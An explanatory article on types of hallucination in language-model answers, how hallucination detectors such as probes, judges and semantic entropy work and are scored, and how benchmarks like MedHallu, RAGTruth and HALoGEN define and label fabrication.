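# Fabrication and other types of hallucination in language model outputs, and why detectors trained on one type often fail on another

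## What counts as a hallucination, and how detectors work and are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is right, and researchers call the faulty output "hallucination". Many of them also build detectors, which score how likely a finished answer is to contain a hallucination. "Hallucination" covers several different faults, and a detector that catches one may miss another.

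Take the question "How does penicillin treat strep throat?" A good answer would be that penicillin stops the streptococcus bacteria from building their cell walls, so that they burst. Here are four bad ones:

- "Strep throat is a bacterial infection that spreads through coughs and sneezes."
- "Penicillin kills bacteria."
- "Penicillin jams the ribosomes of the bacteria, so that they can no longer make proteins."
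- "Penicillin dissolves the bacteria within six hours, as a 2019 trial with 4,210 patients showed."

The line about coughs and sneezes is true but answers a different question (misinterpretation). "Penicillin kills bacteria" is true and on topic but doesn't say how (incomplete information). Blocking ribosomes is a real way to stop bacteria, but it is how other antibiotics, such as erythromycin, work (misattribution). The 2019 trial never took place (fabrication). The question and the three-word answer come from *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,000 medical question-answer pairs that sorts its hallucinated answers into these four types.

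Two of the four answers contain no false statement at all. Whether they are hallucinations depends on the definition.

### Truth and support

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition combines two standards: factuality, which is agreement with what is known about the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a particular source, such as a document the user wants summarised.

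An answer can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose a model is given a chapter from a 1970 medical textbook and asked what causes stomach ulcers according to that chapter. The chapter gives stress and excess acid. An answer that repeats this is faithful but, by present knowledge, mostly false. An answer that names the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is closer to the truth but unfaithful, because nothing in the chapter supports it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat the two standards as two choices of evidence: a source given to the model or retrieved for it, and world knowledge at a stated time. Either kind of evidence may support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined.

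Hallucinations can also be intrinsic, meaning they contradict the source, or extrinsic, meaning they add something the source does not contain. Alansari and Luqman illustrate both with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is intrinsic because the source names Jane Austen. An answer that names Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic if the source does not give that date, even when the date is correct.

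The definitions so far don't quite cover "Penicillin kills bacteria", which is true and which any pharmacology textbook would support. Some classifications extend faithfulness to the user's instructions, so that an answer to the wrong question counts as unfaithful. A definition that covers all four penicillin answers has to be about this broad: a hallucination is a fluent output that is false, that the given source does not support, or that does not answer what the user asked. Annotators who follow a narrower definition will mark the two true answers as correct, and a detector trained on their labels will learn not to flag such answers.

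### What the detectors read

Detectors differ most in what they take as input, and they fall roughly into four families.

Text judges and entailment models examine only text. A judge is usually a second language model prompted to check whether the answer contains an error. An entailment model takes a source and an answer and estimates how far the source implies the answer. Developers can also train a text classifier on annotated answers to mark unsupported passages. All of these work on the output of any model, including one available only through a paid interface. According to *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), they can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never contained because they rely on surface evidence.

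Sampling and uncertainty methods estimate how certain the model is of its answer. Some use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Others ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The best-known of these measures, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the probability. If ten samples about penicillin all describe the cell wall, the entropy is 0. If four describe the cell wall, three the ribosomes and three the bacterial DNA, and each sample counts equally, the entropy is about 1.09 (with natural logarithms), which suggests that the model has no stable answer. Sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and it misses errors that the model repeats every time, because the model appears certain.

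A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. As the model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a list of a few thousand numbers, known as activations or a hidden state. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, trained an early probe to predict whether a statement was true. Most probes since then have needed activations from the model that wrote the answer, which rules out closed models. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this by running the finished answer through a separate open model, the "observer", and probing that model's activations.

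The remaining family checks an answer against retrieved evidence. Such a system splits the answer into individual claims, searches for passages relevant to each, and compares each claim with the passages found. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a language model. A judge or an entailment model often makes the comparison, so this family overlaps with the text family, but a retrieval system also has to find the passages itself. Many experiments skip that step and give the detector gold evidence, the exact passage needed to check the claim.

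### How to train a linear probe

The simplest probes are linear, and the way they are trained makes it fairly clear why they might not transfer well from one type of hallucination to another. The example here is the work of Rathmayr and colleagues.

They began with 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators had marked unsupported passages in the output of six language models. Each answer got the label 1 if it contained any such passage and 0 if it didn't.

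They then extracted activations by running the observer model once over the source documents, question and answer, and recording the hidden states of the answer tokens at a single layer. They averaged these over the tokens to get one vector *h* per answer, with between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers depending on the observer.

Fitting the probe means finding a weight for each of those numbers, which together make up a weight vector *w*, and a constant *b*, so that

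*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*),

comes out near 1 for the hallucinated answers and near 0 for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With thousands of weights and only some 15,000 answers a probe can simply memorise its training set, so Rathmayr and colleagues first compressed each vector to 512 components, which closed most of the gap between performance on training answers and on new ones.

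To score a new answer, the detector extracts the activations in the same way, multiplies them by the fitted weights *w*, adds up the results and *b*, and applies σ. For example, with only two activations, *h* = (1.0, 0.3), and fitted values *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the sum is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77. With the full set of activations, the calculation takes under half a millisecond once the observer has processed the text.

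Labels can come from a model instead of people. Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag individual names, dates and citations in long answers, so they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each one on the web and label it. A human annotator agreed with the model in 84% of 50 checked cases, so their probes learned from fairly noisy labels.

Wherever the labels come from, training uses only the labels themselves, not the reasons an answer was marked 1. It finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups of answers, and that direction might correspond to invention, vagueness, or an accident of how the dataset was assembled.

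### Scores and thresholds

Suppose that a detector has scored eight answers, half of them hallucinated:

| | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Correct answers | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

Pairing every hallucinated answer with every correct one gives 16 pairs. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in 15 of them; in the other, it scores 0.25 and the correct answer scores 0.30. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the share of pairs in which the hallucinated answer scores higher, here 15/16 or 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about medical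 images, one detector scored 0.37 on one model's answers.

To act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold above which an answer counts as hallucinated. The usual default is 0.5. In the example, no score reaches 0.5, so the detector flags nothing even though it ranks the answers very well.

F1 reflects this failure. It combines precision *P*, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, with recall *R*, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). At the default threshold, recall is 0, so F1 is 0. For the correct answers, precision is 0.5 (all eight answers pass as correct and four of them are), recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1, the average of the two F1 values, is 0.33. If the threshold moves to 0.33, the detector flags three hallucinated answers and no correct ones. The two F1 values become 0.86 and 0.89, and macro F1 rises to 0.87,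 although the detector's scores have not changed.

A macro F1 of 0.33 also appears in real experiments. Any detector that puts every answer into one class gets this score on a test with equal numbers of both classes, as *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes for its benchmark of medical answers with small factual alterations. Macro F1 alone doesn't show whether a detector at 0.33 no longer separates the classes at all or ranks answers well but has its threshold in the wrong place.

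Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found a milder case when they repeated Azaria and Mitchell's work in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* On 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b, the last-layer probe had an AUC of 0.77 but was only 64% accurate at the default threshold. Choosing the threshold on held-out examples, which put it at about 0.89 on average, raised accuracy to 73%. Part of the apparent weakness therefore arose because the default threshold was too low for these scores, and a modest amount of labelled data from the new setting was enough to correct that part.

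F1 also depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. If 100 of 200 answers are hallucinated, it flags 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and F1 for the hallucinated class is 0.80. If only 20 of the 200 are hallucinated, it flags 16 rightly and 36 wrongly, and F1 drops to 0.44, even though the detector is just as able to tell the classes apart. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar drop. With the largest observer, their probe had an F1 of 0.763 on a test set where 35% of answers were hallucinated, and about 0.40 on the output of two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of answers.

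In their results, the two measures also rank the detectors differently. The probe beat a trained text detector on AUROC (0.894 to 0.864) but lost to it on F1 at the 0.5 threshold (0.763 to 0.792). F1 figures from different papers are even harder to compare, because some papers fix the threshold in advance and others, such as *HalluScan* (2026), tune it on a validation set.

No family of detectors has the best AUROC everywhere. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with answers from four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the smallest model, methods that use only output text averaged 0.661, those that use probabilities 0.665, and those that use internal states 0.659. Scores varied far more within a family, and two detectors that read internal states got 0.755 and 0.567. One method can still clearly beat another in a particular comparison.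 Obeso and colleagues report 0.87 for linear probes against 0.71 for semantic entropy on long answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked their observers whether an answer was unsupported, the replies scored between 0.42 and 0.73, against 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same observers. Those observers had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to stronger judges. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found a plain language-model judge competitive with specialised detectors.

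Some datasets are harder than others, even for a detector trained on them. In OpenHalDet, where every dataset has its own training portion, Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe scored 0.93 on one model's calls to software tools and 0.67 on the same model's summaries. A low score on new material therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a detector failed to transfer. The fair comparison is with a detector trained on the new material.

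### The transfer claim

In MedHallu, 76% of the hallucinated answers are misinterpretations of the question and only 0.5% are fabrications, so a detector trained on it learns almost entirely from other types of hallucination. Kwok and colleagues argue that this matters because fabrications follow a different data distribution. Their evidence is that detectors trained mainly on other hallucinations perform poorly on fabrications.

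The general claim is that, for any two types of hallucination, a detector trained to distinguish correct answers from the first type will be much worse at distinguishing correct answers from the second type than a detector trained on the second type.

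## Four types of faulty answer and the borders between them

Testing this claim requires a way to sort hallucinations into types. MedHallu's scheme is a natural place to start, because Kwok and colleagues built their own benchmark out of MedHallu. Pandit and colleagues define its four types roughly as follows:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Misunderstands the question and gives an irrelevant response | Does high-dose vitamin C improve survival in sepsis? "Vitamin C is water-soluble vitamin that plays a role in immune function" |
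| Incomplete information | Stays on topic but omits details essential to the answer | How does penicillin treat strep throat? "Penicillin kills bacteria." |
| Misattribution | Gives a false biological mechanism, pathway or disease process | How does aspirin reduce inflammation? By blocking calcium channels in immune cells |
| Fabrication | Invents research methods, statistics or clinical outcomes | How often does knee ligament surgery succeed? In 99.7% of 10,543 patients, with a "quantum-guided" technique |

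Aspirin works by blocking cyclooxygenase, an enzyme that helps make the prostaglandins behind inflammation. Calcium channels are real, and some blood-pressure drugs block them, so the aspirin answer wrongly links a real drug to a real mechanism, whereas the knee-surgery answer relies on trials that never happened.

Pandit and colleagues adapted these types from an older scheme for general-knowledge questions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowHalu*, had listed six types. They called five of them "non-fabrication" hallucinations, meaning that the answer gives a fact but not the one the user wanted:

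- Vague answer: the primary language in Barcelona is "European languages".
- Parroting: asked for the title of John Steinbeck's novel about the Dust Bowl, the model replies that Steinbeck wrote about the Dust Bowl.
- Misinterpretation: asked for the capital of France, it replies that France is in Europe.
- Negation or incomplete information: the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is "Not written by Charles Dickens".
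- Overgeneralisation: asked what types of film Christopher Nolan has worked on, it replies "Biographical film".

Their sixth type, fabrication, covers any false detail. Their example is an answer that dates the song "The Sound of Silence" to 1966 instead of 1964. But Simon & Garfunkel released an album called *Sounds of Silence* in 1966, so the model may have given the song the album's date, which would make the error a misattribution.

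MedHallu has no vague, parroting or overgeneralised answers. Pandit and colleagues dropped these types because extremely vague or repetitive answers that still fool another model are hard to write, and because they considered these faults closer to style than to substance. They kept misinterpretation, redefined incomplete information as omission, replaced the broad "fabrication" category with a narrower one about research evidence, and added misattribution.

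The changes left a gap in the classification. Suppose a study found that a drug lowers blood pressure and a model answers that the drug raises it. The answer addresses the question, gives no mechanism and cites no research. It could loosely be called an invented clinical outcome, but none of the four types fits it well. In KnowHalu's scheme it would be a fabrication. This gap considerably affects what MedHallu contains.

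### Should a true answer count as a hallucination?

Misinterpretation and incomplete information need not involve a falsehood, as the vitamin C and penicillin answers show.

Zhang and colleagues argue for counting such answers as hallucinations because users need specific answers, and a detector that only checks facts will miss vague ones. Their system therefore starts by having a language model try to extract from the answer what the question asked for, such as the name of a language. If the model finds nothing suitable, it returns "NONE", and the system labels the answer a hallucination without checking any facts. They chose this indirect method because a model asked directly to spot non-fabrication hallucinations flagged many correct answers.

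They tested the check on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer, using the model Starling-7B and passages from Wikipedia. Fact-checking alone caught 52% or 53% of the hallucinated answers, depending on how the system represented the evidence. Adding the extraction step raised this to 68% in both cases, while the share of correct answers that passed fell by less than two percentage points. The gain suggests that a fair number of the hallucinated answers were true but unhelpful, which a fact check isn't designed to catch. The exact number is unclear, because some of the extra catches may have been false answers that the fact check had missed.

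Counting vague truths as correct also gives developers an incentive to make a model's answers less informative, since doing so can lower its measured hallucination rate.

However, most people use "hallucination" to mean something false or made up. Kwok and colleagues describe hallucinated content as factually incorrect or nonsensical, and Pandit and colleagues introduce hallucinations as "factually incorrect or unverifiable information", which doesn't fit two of their types well. A more serious objection is that completeness comes in degrees. "Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls" is enough for most patients, but a pharmacology examiner would want to hear which enzymes it blocks. Whether the answer is complete depends on who asked, unlike whether a trial with 4,210 patients took place.

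The extraction step finds no language, capital or author in "I don't know", so a strict reading of the rule makes it a hallucination, although it may be the most honest reply available. For summaries, Zhang and colleagues drop this step and look only for details that the source document doesn't support, so a summary that leaves out the document's main point could pass.

It seems best to put these true but incomplete answers in a separate class, whatever it is called. Someone who reads "Penicillin kills bacteria" has learned nothing untrue and needs a fuller answer rather than a correction. The distinction also affects how to interpret a transfer experiment. If hallucination is defined narrowly enough to exclude these answers, a detector that lets them pass has not failed.

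### Two senses of misattribution

In MedHallu, misattribution means giving a wrong mechanism, but in research on citations it usually means giving a wrong source. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which concerns computing dissertations, uses "misattributed findings" for cases where the cited paper exists and its details are correct, but its text does not support the claim.

The sentence "Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls, as Alexander Fleming showed in 1929" gives the correct mechanism but the wrong source. Fleming's paper of that year reported that a mould acted against bacteria, but did not identify the cell wall as the target. The aspirin answer, by contrast, gives a wrong mechanism and no source. A pharmacologist could reject it from memory, but might well accept the sentence about Fleming. There is little reason to assume that a detector trained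 on one sense of misattribution will catch the other, and a dataset's label doesn't show which sense its makers had in mind.

### Hard cases

The best-documented border between misattribution and fabrication also occurs in citations, when real authors get credit for a paper that doesn't exist. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 hallucinated citations from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented and another 27 mixed real and invented details, which Ansari calls "partial attribute corruption".

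This mixed group contains different kinds of error. One citation names a real paper about a reasoning test called MuSR, but omits two of its authors, adds another person and gives the wrong conference. This is a misattribution because the paper exists. Another citation lists nine researchers who published together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers. It could be a garbled reference to their real paper or an invented paper credited to real researchers, and the citation alone isn't enough to tell which.

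Other papers classify citation errors differently. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a reference is fabricated if the paper doesn't exist and corrupted if a real paper has wrong details. A citation that credits an invented paper to a real author is therefore a fabrication. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* would put the same citation under "metadata corruption" because some of its details are valid, and *CiteAudit* (2026) would list it as a title-level error. The most workable test is probably whether the cited work exists. A citation to a nonexistent work is then a fabrication even if its authors are real, and wrong details about an existing work are misattributions. The citation with nine authors is still hard to classify under this test.

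Ansari found one citation that is hard to classify as fabrication for a different reason. It refers to a computer-vision paper that doesn't exist, but the same false reference had already appeared in an early version of someone else's paper. Ansari suggests that the language model learned it from there. If so, the model repeated the false reference, and "content the model invents" doesn't quite describe it.

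A single sentence can also be hard to classify when it gives a wrong result for a real trial. The RECOVERY trial, a large British study of treatments for Covid-19, found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those who received oxygen without a ventilator. Suppose a model writes that RECOVERY found a reduction of one half among ventilated patients. The sentence contains a fabrication because the result is invented. If the model had written "a fifth", the error would be a misattribution, because that is the trial's real result for a different group of patients. Both sentences have the same form and the trial report contradicts both, so telling them apart requires a guess about where the number came from.

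Pandit and colleagues' instructions to the model that wrote MedHallu's hallucinations include an example of a wrong mechanism supported by an invented study. The question is what primarily causes type 1 diabetes. The correct answer is that the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. The hallucinated answer is that a virus attacks the pancreas, and a separate justification cites a 2018 study in the "Journal of Pancreatic Research" and an expert named Emily Hartman. The answer is a misattribution, and a fairly subtle one, because researchers do suspect certain viruses of triggering the immune attack. The supporting evidence is a fabrication. Labeling each claim separately records both errors, while a single label for the whole text records only one.

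Mixtures like this may be common. Ansari assigned each of the 100 citations a main category based on its most obvious fault, and found at least one other fault in each. Some of this overlap comes from how the categories are defined, since a plausible but invented title counts as a separate fault. One person also did all the coding. Still, a scheme that allowed only one type per item would have lost information about all 100 citations.

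Omissions are also difficult because some misinform the reader, while others only leave them uninformed. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone did not help patients who needed no oxygen. Suppose someone with mild Covid-19 asks whether the drug would help them, and a model replies that it "reduced deaths in a large trial". The reply is true, but the reader will probably conclude, wrongly, that the drug would help them. By MedHallu's definition this is incomplete information, the same type as "Penicillin kills bacteria", which is only uninformative. A useful test is whether the missing detail would reverse the reader's conclusion. If it would, the case for calling the answer a hallucination is much stronger, even for people who otherwise require a hallucination to be false.

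### How Pandit and colleagues made the examples

MedHallu takes its questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on abstracts of biomedical papers. Experts had annotated 1,000 of the questions, and Pandit and colleagues drew the other 9,000 at random from a much larger machine-labelled part of PubMedQA. UTAustin-AIHealth calls the first 1,000 samples "human-annotated" on its page for the dataset, but this describes only the PubMedQA material, because a language model wrote all the hallucinated answers.

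That model was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It received the question, the correct answer, the relevant text from the abstract, and descriptions and examples of the four types. It had to write a wrong answer that resembled the correct one and was within 10% of its length. Pandit and colleagues let it choose the type because they found that this worked better than assigning one.

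Each candidate then went through two checks. In the first, three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) each received the candidate and the correct answer, without the abstract, and picked the more accurate of the two. The candidate passed if at least one model picked it. Candidates picked by one model were labeled "easy", those picked by two "medium", and those picked by all three "hard".

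The other check was meant to ensure that the candidate didn't just restate the correct answer. An entailment model estimated how strongly the hallucinated answer *H* implies the correct answer *G*, and the reverse, and the pipeline took the smaller value:

*E*(*H*, *G*) = min(NLI(*H* → *G*), NLI(*G* → *H*)).

The candidate passed if *E* was below 0.75. Suppose *H* is "Penicillin kills bacteria" and *G* is the full explanation about cell walls. The explanation implies that penicillin kills bacteria, so NLI(*G* → *H*) might be 0.95. The short answer doesn't mention cell walls, so NLI(*H* → *G*) might be 0.10. The minimum is 0.10, so the answer passes. The check establishes that the two answers differ in meaning, but not that the hallucinated one is false. This is what the definition of incomplete information requires, but it also means that a correct answer which stresses a different finding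 could pass.

When a candidate failed, GPT-4o mini suggested how to make it less detectable and Qwen2.5-14B generated another. If all five attempts failed, the pipeline kept the candidate most similar to the correct answer and labelled it easy, so part of the dataset never fooled any model.

None of these checks covered the type label, which the generator assigned and which often fits poorly. One published example asks whether visual loss from amblyopia ("lazy eye") is permanent. The correct answer is that older people who lose sight in their good eye can regain some sight in the weak one. The hallucinated answer says the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood. It is labeled "incomplete information", although it directly contradicts the correct answer.

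The correct answers also have problems. MedHallu's correct answer to the question of whether poor sleep predicts depression and disability retirement is "Lack of baseline diagnostic interviews; sleep quality based on self-report." This lists the study's limitations instead of answering the question, so it would be a misinterpretation by MedHallu's own definition.

### Why misinterpretation dominates

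Of the 10,000 hallucinated answers, 7,600 are labeled misinterpretation, 1,222 incomplete information, 1,129 misattribution and 49 fabrication. Pandit and colleagues don't explain the imbalance, but the way they made the examples suggests several causes.

The form of the questions is probably the most important factor. Most PubMedQA questions can be answered yes or no. One asks whether nitric oxide levels are linked to disease activity in Egyptian patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The easiest wrong answer reverses the finding, and the generator wrote "Lower nitric oxide levels are associated with higher disease activity". As with the blood-pressure drug above, none of the four types fits a reversed finding well. The generator labelled this answer a misinterpretation, along with many similar ones, so MedHallu's misinterpretation class consists largely of plain wrong answers. Training a detector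 on this class mostly doesn't teach it to recognise true but irrelevant text, even though the vitamin C example is of that kind.

The generator may also have produced some types more often because its instructions listed them first. The published outline of those instructions lists misinterpretation, incomplete information, misattribution and fabrication, in that order, and their frequencies fall in the same order. This is weak evidence because there were only four types and their order was fixed, and shuffling the list would have tested the explanation.

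Several instructions discouraged fabrication in particular. Pandit and colleagues told the generator to put citations and other support in a justification separate from the answer, and the finished dataset leaves out the justifications. The tight length limit left little room for an invented trial in the answer itself, and the instruction to avoid bold or outlandish claims would rule out most answers like the one about knee surgery. Filtering may have removed more fabrications if they were easy to spot, but Pandit and colleagues don't report how many candidates of each type failed.

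The figure of 0.5% also understates how much invented evidence the dataset contains. One answer about immune cells in chronic sinusitis reverses the real finding and supports this with a study by "Lee et al. (2021)" that appears to be invented, but the answer is labelled misinterpretation. Another, about bacteria and preterm birth, cites a similar study by "Jones et al. (2021)" and is labelled fabrication. The 49 answers labelled fabrication are those for which the generator named fabrication as its method. More answers than that must contain some fabricated evidence, though nobody seems to have counted them. MedHallu therefore gives a detector more fabrication to train on than the type shares imply, which weakens the argument that its training data contains almost none.

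For the same reasons, the shares are a poor estimate of how often language models make each kind of error in ordinary use. They measure how often one model chose each kind when told to write deceptive answers, within a length limit, to one type of question.

### Detection rates by type

Pandit and colleagues also measured how often a judge flagged each type. The judge was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they prompted and did not train for the task. Their text and their bar chart give different results:

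| Type | Answers | Fooled all three filter models | Detected, according to the text | Detected, according to the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | 1,222 | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Misattribution | 1,129 | 34% | 68% | 70% |
| Misinterpretation | 7,600 | 35% | 68.8% | 64% |
| Fabrication | 49 | 37% | 76.6% | 69% |

From the figures in the text, Pandit and colleagues conclude that outright fabrication is easier to detect than subtle changes to real information. The fabrication rate can't bear much weight. If it rests on 49 answers, its standard error is

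√(0.766 × 0.234 / 49) ≈ 0.06,

so a 95% interval is roughly 12 percentage points either way, from 65% to 88%. The rates for misattribution and misinterpretation both lie inside it. For comparison, the same calculation gives about 3 points either way for misattribution and 1 point for misinterpretation.

The 76.6% figure can't be a share of 49 answers, because 37 correct detections would give 75.5% and 38 would give 77.6%. It would fit 36 out of 47, if two answers had been dropped. The chart's 69% does fit 34 out of 49, and if that figure is right, fabrication was no easier to detect than misattribution. Either way, the data don't show that fabrication is the easiest type to detect.

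The low rate for incomplete information is much firmer. It is the same in the text and the chart, it rests on more than a thousand answers, and the gap to the next type is at least 10 points. But part of the gap may come from the judge's instructions. Pandit and colleagues told the judge to look for "a factual contradiction between the answer and the world knowledge", and a true but incomplete answer contradicts nothing. They also gave the judge KnowHalu's description of incomplete information, which is pointing out what is not true without supplying what is. "Penicillin kills bacteria" doesn't match that description, so a judge that followed these instructions closely would not have marked it as a hallucination. It is hard to say how much this lowered the rate, since some answers with the label, like the one about amblyopia, are simply false.

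The rates also cover only hallucinated answers, so a judge that flagged everything would score 100% on all four types. Correct answers have no type, so there is no separate false-alarm rate for each type. The rates are further limited to answers that passed the pipeline's filter, which selected them for their ability to fool three models, one of them closely related to the judge.

These figures measure how difficult each type is for one judge. They don't show whether detection transfers between types, because the judge was not trained on one type and then tested on another. Incomplete information, for instance, may be hard even for a detector trained on it. MedHallu has enough examples to test transfer from misinterpretation to incomplete information, if its labels can be trusted. It has only 49 examples of fabrication, too few to train a useful detector for comparison and still leave enough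 for a meaningful test.

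## What "fabrication" means in different classifications

Other datasets contain far more than 49 fabrications, but their makers define the term differently. Some check an answer against a document or the web, others against the model's training data, and in one benchmark a single wrong word in an otherwise correct answer counts as a fabrication. Two "fabrication detectors" can therefore be built to detect quite different things.

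### Fabrication as missing evidence

The linear probe described earlier was trained on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 answers from models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models were given a source and a task, such as answering a question or describing a restaurant. Annotators labelled an unsupported passage "conflict" if the source contradicted it and "baseless information" if the source neither contained nor contradicted it. Each label has an evident and a subtle version.

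Evident baseless information is the category closest to fabrication. In one example, the source reports that a couple divorced in 1968, and the model adds that they later reconciled. In another, a restaurant's record mentions takeaway, and the model writes that the restaurant also delivers. Subtle baseless information covers smaller inferences, such as writing "cooked onions" when the recipe lists only onions.

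All of this could be true, and the restaurant may well deliver. Niu and colleagues still count such details as hallucinations, because models often get them wrong and may rely on outdated knowledge. They add an extra flag to passages that may be true, which make up 1,928 of the 14,289 marked passages (13%) and 846 of the 2,927 in question answering (29%). Counting these passages as hallucinations is sensible if the user told the model to use only the documents. But a detector that checks facts against the world should accept many of them, and each one it accepts would count as a miss on RAGTruth.

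Another 11% of the marked passages come from blank fields. If a restaurant's record has no entry for outdoor seating and the model writes that the restaurant has none, that statement gets the label "evident baseless information", as the invented reconciliation does.

Many users of RAGTruth combine its four labels into one. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a marked passage of any type, as Rathmayr and colleagues did for their probe. Detectors trained this way learn from conflicts and baseless additions together, so their scores don't show how well they catch each type.

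Also in 2024, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, proposed a scheme that uses the web as evidence instead of a given document. People usually call it FAVA, after the detector that came with it. It has six types, which Mishra and colleagues illustrate with the footballer Lionel Messi:

- Entity: a wrong date of birth.
- Relation: Messi "acquired" the club Paris Saint-Germain, when the club acquired him.
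- Contradictory sentence: he was never captain of Argentina.
- Invented: he has a famous "airplane kick".
- Subjective: he is the best player in the world.
- Unverifiable: he enjoys singing to his family.

An invented error involves something that doesn't exist. An unverifiable error is about real people or things, but a search finds no evidence for or against it. The choice between the two labels depends on how confidently an annotator can conclude from a failed search that something doesn't exist. That conclusion is easier to draw about a famous footballer's signature kick than about his habits at home. Two annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but 60% on its exact type.

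Even within this one category, difficulty varied with the model that wrote the text. The FAVA detector had an F1 of 0.17 for invented errors in ChatGPT's answers, with 50% recall and 10% precision. For answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the F1 was 0.52 in the main results, but the precision and recall in the appendix work out to an F1 of 0.35. Both figures are at least twice the ChatGPT score.

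Surveys tend to define fabrication differently. Alansari and Luqman divide factual errors into contradictions and fabrications, and define a fabrication as a response that cannot be verified against real-world information. Their definition puts the airplane kick and the singing in the same class. *HALO* (2023) had used nearly the same definition, with a detailed history of dragons on Earth as its example. *HAD* (2025) extends an earlier survey scheme of this kind. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, uses a stricter definition, which requires that the concept or fact not exist.

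When researchers separate contradiction from fabrication, fabrication can be the smaller class. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from one 9-billion-parameter model, 58.9% of the marked errors are factual contradictions and 11.1% are factual fabrications. The share of fabrications varies by subject and reaches 28.7% in geography.

### Fabrication as an error without a basis in the training data

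*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by where they probably came from. An error is Type A if the correct fact was in the model's training data. It is Type B if the training data contained the incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context. It is Type C, which the paper calls fabrication, if the training data contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one.

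Ravichander and colleagues collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and traced samples of the errors back to large text collections. One sample came from requests for Python programs, which usually import packages of ready-made code. They looked up each imported name in the official package index and counted a missing name as a hallucination. Such names would usually be considered clear fabrications, since the model appears to have named a package that doesn't exist.

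Many of the names were in the training text. For OLMo, the only one of the eight models analyzed with public training data, the search found 28 of 73 names (38%). For Llama-3-70B it found 21 of 29 (72%), but it searched a public collection that may only resemble the model's real training data. The scheme classes names found this way as Type B errors. Some were the names of files inside a project, and others were the names of packages no longer in use.

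A few of the listed names were probably not errors. One of them, "rest_framework", is what a programmer should write to import a popular web tool, and a program with this import would run. The index lists the tool as "djangorestframework". Ravichander and colleagues mention such mismatches as one source of the hallucinated names.

The scheme can also exclude wholly invented answers from "fabrication". Asked about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, some models describe one, although Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Ravichander and colleagues classified such answers by what the training data contained. The error was Type A if each man's dates of birth and death appeared in a document with his name, and Type B if a single document named both men. It was Type C, or fabrication, only if the dates of at least one man were missing, which meant the model had no chance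 to learn that the meeting was impossible.

An error can also be both Type A and Type B. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of training data that includes accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii alongside conspiracy sites claiming he was born in Kenya.

These types may help a developer decide how to reduce errors, but they are poor targets for a detector. The same false sentence can be Type B when one model writes it and Type C when another does, so a detector that reads only the text cannot tell the types apart. For closed models, nobody outside the company can assign the labels. The search covers only facts stated outright, so an error may look like Type C even when the training data implied the correct answer.

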